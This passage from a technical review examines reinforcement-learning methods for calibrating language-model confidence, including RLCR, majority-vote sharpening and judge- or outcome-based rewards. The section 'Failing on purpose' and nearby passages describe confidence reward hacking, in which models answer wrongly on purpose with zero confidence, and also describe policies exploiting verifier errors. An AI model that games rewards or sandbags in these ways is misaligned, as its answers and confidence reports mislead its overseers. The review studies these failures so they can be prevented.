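| Model and test | Accuracy before | Calibration error before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
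| Gemma 2, ARC Easy (school science) | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiArith (arithmetic) | 79.4% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |

PPO lowered calibration error in four of the six cases and raised it very slightly in the other two, while DPO raised it in five of the six. The improvement therefore depends on the algorithm, and the paper's claim that calibration improved on all the tasks is too broad.

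Calibration improved most for Gemma on ARC Easy because the model had been mostly underconfident there. It was right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of its calibration error of 0.161, and the rest must have been underconfidence. Training an underconfident model to be surer of its answers brings its confidence closer to its accuracy.

Accuracy gains probably explain some of the other improvements in calibration. Phi-2's calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell by 5.5 points while its accuracy rose by 6.7. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose by 5 points but its calibration error fell by only 1, which suggests it also became more confident. The exception is MultiArith, where Qwen's calibration error fell even though its accuracy also fell, by 1.4 points.

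### When sharpening helps

Rewarding a model for answers it already favours sharpens its distribution, giving the favoured answer a growing share of the probability. He et al. analysed this for a reward of 1 when an answer matches the majority of the model's samples and 0 otherwise. Under the usual penalized objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64 after one full step, then to 0.83 and 0.93 if each step started from the last. They proved that, whether or not the majority answer is right, its probability approaches 1 as long as it remains the majority answer and each update makes it more likely.

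Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives its favoured one a probability of 0.60. Sharpening raises this to 0.99. The effect depends on how often the favoured answer is right:

| Favoured answer is right | Accuracy of one sample, before | After | Confidence minus accuracy of favoured answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 59% | 94% | −0.35 | +0.04 |
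| 60% of the time | 52% | 60% | 0 | +0.39 |
| 30% of the time | 46% | 30% | +0.30 | +0.69 |

In the top row, sharpening improves both accuracy and calibration, as it does for Gemma on ARC Easy. In the bottom row, it harms both. In the middle row, accuracy improves but a perfectly calibrated model becomes badly overconfident. This row is the easiest to misread, because someone who tracked only accuracy would think the training had succeeded.

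The same reasoning applies when the reward is a frozen P(True), with the judge's favourite in place of the majority answer.

Experiments by He and colleagues fit this account. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on about 17,000 maths problems with the majority-vote reward. At first this worked as well as training on the answer key, or better. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tried five rewards based on the model's own confidence or agreement, with many settings, and nearly all eventually failed in this way. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps.

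They also trained the model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its most likely answer without changing whether that answer was right. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

RLSF may have avoided collapse because it scored the solutions once, with a frozen model, and its training may have stopped while sharpening still helped. Van Niekerk and colleagues reported calibration error, while He and colleagues tracked accuracy and agreement, so better calibration in the first study does not contradict the collapse in the second.

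Over 600 training steps, accuracy collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. In one test, the majority answers to the 32 training problems were almost all wrong at the start, yet training still improved results on other competition problems. However, avoiding a collapse in accuracy does not guarantee calibration. With 32 problems, the model's samples became nearly unanimous, so agreement between them no longer showed which answers were doubtful.

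The number of training steps before a model collapses roughly indicates how well its confidence matches its accuracy. He et al. counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards were accurate. The count ranged from 34 to 383 across seven models, and models that lasted longer generally gained more from later training on an answer key. The test used settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, and it generated less than a fifth as many tokens as a full training run.

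## Which rewards keep the score tied to the truth?

A reward keeps a confidence score tied to the truth if it compares the score with whether the answer was right. Rewarding a high score doesn't do this, and rewarding only an accurate score can train a model to favor wrong answers. Rewarding a right answer and subtracting the squared error of the score avoids both problems, and it has greatly reduced calibration error in experiments. Most of those experiments trained confidence stated in words, so they are indirect evidence about P(True).

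### Three rewards compared

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and the model gives it a confidence of q. The simplest reward is q itself, as when a model is rewarded with its own P(True). This reward is highest at q = 1, whatever p is.

Another option is to penalize the squared error, so the reward is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The average reward is then

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

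This is highest at q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest probability always gets the best average score, and the Brier score is the best-known example. But a model that reports q = p still loses p(1 − p) on average, and this loss is 0 when p is 0, so the model can get the top score by giving an answer that has no chance of being right and reporting a confidence of 0.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding 1 for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its average reward is

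p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Honesty is still best, and an honest model earns p², so it gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For p = 0.7, the three rewards compare as follows:

| Reward | Honest, q = 0.7 | Overconfident, q = 1 | Deliberately wrong, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Minus squared error | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

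The bonus must be large enough relative to the penalty, or a model can score higher by failing on purpose. If the squared error counts double, an honest model averages p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4, trying loses 0.08 on average. The logarithmic score, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalties have no limit. With a bonus of 1, trying scores higher than failing on purpose only when p is above about 0.65, and Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus is large enough for every p.

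Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this failure confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Under proper scoring, an honest model's average reward rises with p, its probability of being right, at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one even at q = 0. RLCR only just meets this condition, because both earn 0 there. If the squared error counts double, the reward fails the condition, because at q = 0 a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

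RLCR can also be read as an exam with a random penalty for guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a blank scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. Answering raises the expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is right, is above t. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the score over different values of t always gives a reward that the model can't expect to increase by misstating its confidence. RLCR is the case in which t has density 2(1 − t), which makes mild penalties more common than harsh ones.

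### Failing on purpose

To see whether models exploit these rewards, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to answer questions and state its confidence. One dataset was a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They removed two documents at random, which left some questions without the information needed to answer them. Accuracy after training was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
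|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the squared error reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, since failing on purpose increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

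We can tell from the theory which rewards a model could exploit, but not when it will exploit them. Doubling the squared-error term had almost no effect on the maths dataset BigMath but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, DeepMath. Damani and colleagues trained a larger model on similar HotpotQA data with the bonus and the logarithmic score, and it kept an accuracy of 59.5%. But in a toy guessing game with very uncertain outcomes, a model trained with the same reward gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 nearly every time.

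A reward that can't be gamed may still train a model badly. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with one such reward, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, scored only 33% on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone.

### How well RLCR works

The main RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some of them missing key documents. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and then stated a confidence between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on correctness, and with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on the same kind of labels. They also tested the models on six datasets not used in training:

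| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other tasks, accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

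RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. But the model could also have nearly eliminated calibration error by stating 62% confidence, roughly its accuracy, for every answer. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.24 this constant would get, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. The average probability of the answer's tokens in the model trained on correctness ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better (AUROC 0.72), although its calibration error was 0.36.

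On other tasks, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training but still large. The gain also depends on the model. With Qwen3 8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

RLCR's reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's answers raised their calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

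On maths, RLCR and the classifier had the same calibration error, 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RLCR. Its calibration error on MATH-500 was 0.065. Its calibration was worse on the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, where its overconfidence (calibration error counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy) was 0.243, compared with 0.108 for a probe on a model trained only on correctness. Changing the weight on the squared error traded accuracy against calibration without reliably improving both.

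### Training only the confidence

The bonus is unnecessary if the reward can't change the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer trivia questions and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treated each answer as fixed and trained only the confidence. The reward was the logarithmic score, with confidence kept slightly away from 0 and 1 to keep the penalty finite. A logarithmic score without a bonus destroyed accuracy in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but here accuracy stayed at 63.1% because the model couldn't learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

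On TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. Ranking improved much more than it did with RLCR, though on different questions. A probe trained on the model's activations was about as well calibrated (error of 0.019) but ranked answers less well (AUROC of 0.817).

The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, calibration error barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.293, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

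Damani and colleagues similarly applied the squared-error reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but fell to zero when they applied the same reward to the whole response. Calibration error was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so most of the improvement was in the average level of confidence. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge may help each other, or that a model already trained hard on correctness is a poor starting point.

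### From stated confidence to P(True)

None of these experiments shows that training stated confidence also improves P(True). Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured P(True) only as an untrained baseline. Its calibration error was 0.369 and its AUROC 0.592, about the same as for untrained stated confidence.

The nearest evidence comes from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which trained a model's stated confidence and then read the model's probabilities for the ten digits that could follow "0." in that confidence. The probability-weighted average of those digits also improved, with its AUROC rising from 0.836 to 0.877. But those digits are part of the stated confidence that the training targeted, while P(True) uses a different question and different tokens.

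A safer approach is to train the token probability directly, which requires a different kind of update. Confidence statements are part of the sampled text, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can make good ones more likely. But it would treat P(True) in the RLCR formula as a fixed number, so it would never directly correct the judge.

A reward equal to P(True) always favours a more lenient judge. Differentiating the squared error with respect to P(True) fixes this, because training then raises P(True) only while it is below the probability that the answer is correct, and lowers it once it is above.

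Several methods already do this with other tokens. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and trains it directly on the calibration loss. On coding problems, it found that even after RLCR, stated confidence clustered on a few values that were the same for right and wrong answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the model's probabilities over a set of confidence tokens, which favours the token nearest the true chance of being right. The LaSeR score of Yang and colleagues is computed from the probability of an unused token and is also trained with squared error. Supervised fine-tuning on "Yes" and "No" labels is the closest match to P(True), because its loss is a proper scoring rule applied to the verdict token. This fine-tuning restored much of the calibration lost in earlier experiments.

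### Matching a judge instead of the truth

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, used another model's scores. Qwen3 4B answered a prompt and then scored its own answer from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scored the same answer. Training alternated between reinforcement learning, which rewarded Qwen3 4B for getting high scores from GPT-5.4 and for predicting them accurately, and fine-tuning only the score tokens to match GPT-5.4's scores.

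Training on just 160 prompts raised agreement with GPT-5.4 from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, which means the typical error fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3. A version of RLCR adapted to the same task reached 0.68 with about 5,000 prompts. However, training went through the 160 prompts 15 times, and GPT-5.4 had to mark the new answers each time, so the prompt count understates the amount of marking required.

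The paper calls this agreement calibration, but it measures how well self-scores match a judge's scores, not how often answers are right. If GPT-5.4 gives a convincing error a 9 for correctness, a self-score of 9 counts as accurate. Agreement also rose with two judges not used in training, from 0.59 to 0.67 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.65 to 0.71 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a quirk of GPT-5.4 is unlikely to explain the rise. But the judges may share errors, as they did in Zhou's experiments, and nobody compared the scores with human ratings.

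### Agents that predict failure

A task that ends in clear success or failure provides an outside signal for training an agent. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent rated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed from 0 to 100. The reward compared this number with the final outcome, using variants of the Brier score plus a small term that encouraged spread in the confidence numbers.

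Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the variant. But the agent's average confidence also fell, from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so, as Hathidara points out, much of the improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare.

A constant confidence of 0.057 would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054, so over all steps they did little or no better than the constant. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses a standard decomposition of the Brier score to separate reliability (how closely scores match frequencies) from resolution (how far they usefully depart from the base rate). The constant has perfect reliability but no resolution.

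The agents did gain some resolution early in the task. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

This gain came from recognizing which tasks were hard. The agent did not get detectably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which best-of-N requires. In a separate run on another text game, TextWorld, the agent did get better at this in the first few steps.

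The choice of scoring rule made little difference to ranking in tests on recorded attempts at an online shopping task. Six confidence rewards produced AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88, compared with 0.56 for a reward with no confidence term. One of the six, absolute error, isn't a proper scoring rule. It can still harm calibration despite its good AUROC, because a model minimizes average absolute error by reporting 0 or 1.

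*Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes in training without rewarding confidence. The model predicts whether a verifier will accept its answer, and training gives extra weight to answers where the prediction was wrong. On science questions, the share of answers that failed after the model predicted success dropped from 73% to 24%. With ordinary training it also dropped, from 75% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new weighting. Giving extra weight to every failure, predicted or not, brought the share to 25%.

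### How little outside information is enough?

Nearly all of these methods depend on an outside signal of correctness, whether an answer key, a game's result or another model's grades. How much of that signal they need depends on what has gone wrong.

Correcting the overall level of the scores takes very few labels. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), fitting a temperature with 10 labelled items for each type of decision gave a calibration error of 0.089, and using 320 only reduced it to 0.078. Platt scaling had a lower error than temperature scaling from 40 items onward and reached 0.046 with 320. Training may also need few labels if the model already has the information. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found signs in a model's activations that training sharpened an existing confidence signal instead of creating a new one.

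The labels can contain errors, as long as they are not the model's own errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence by looking up the results of similar past attempts. A judge that never saw the answer key labelled those attempts correctly 91% of the time, and its labels worked almost as well as the true ones. Labels from the model's own majority votes failed. When the majority was wrong, they raised confidence by 0.13 to 0.25 compared with true labels, because they marked the model's repeated errors as successes. Having a judge answer the question itself before grading is useful for the same reason.

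In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, without labels, to bring their stated confidence closer to their P(True). This reduced calibration error by 56% to 78% because P(True) was better calibrated than stated confidence in those models. The method does not correct for P(True) being inflated by earlier training.

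If the model keeps changing during training, a few labels collected beforehand are not enough to keep its probabilities calibrated. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) trained models repeatedly on their own outputs. When half the training data came from an outside reference set, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.192 after five rounds with a temperature fitted at the start, and 0.078 with a temperature refitted on labels every round. A temperature chosen without labels, by matching entropy, did as well, at 0.074. Adjusting the temperature may not work when a reward pushes the model to produce convincing errors, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of answers.

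When a policy can exploit a verifier's errors, the verifier needs new labels for the answers it currently sees. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, the policy reached a true score of 0.18 with a frozen verifier, 0.30 and still rising with one that kept learning from new outcomes, and 0.87 with one that could not be fooled. In Chen and Pan's image experiments, outside scores for one image in 16 were enough to reverse the decline. The shared judge in *Soft-SVeRL* needed labelled examples and a penalty on "Yes" votes. These settings differ too much to suggest a general minimum for outside labels.

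Checking for inflation takes fewer labels than preventing it. Suppose only 75% of the answers that a judge scores at about 0.9 are now right. With 100 labelled answers from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.04, so the 0.15 gap would be easy to see. Smaller differences take more labels to detect. In one comparison in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), it took about 750 labels to confirm that a base model was better calibrated than its instruction-tuned version.
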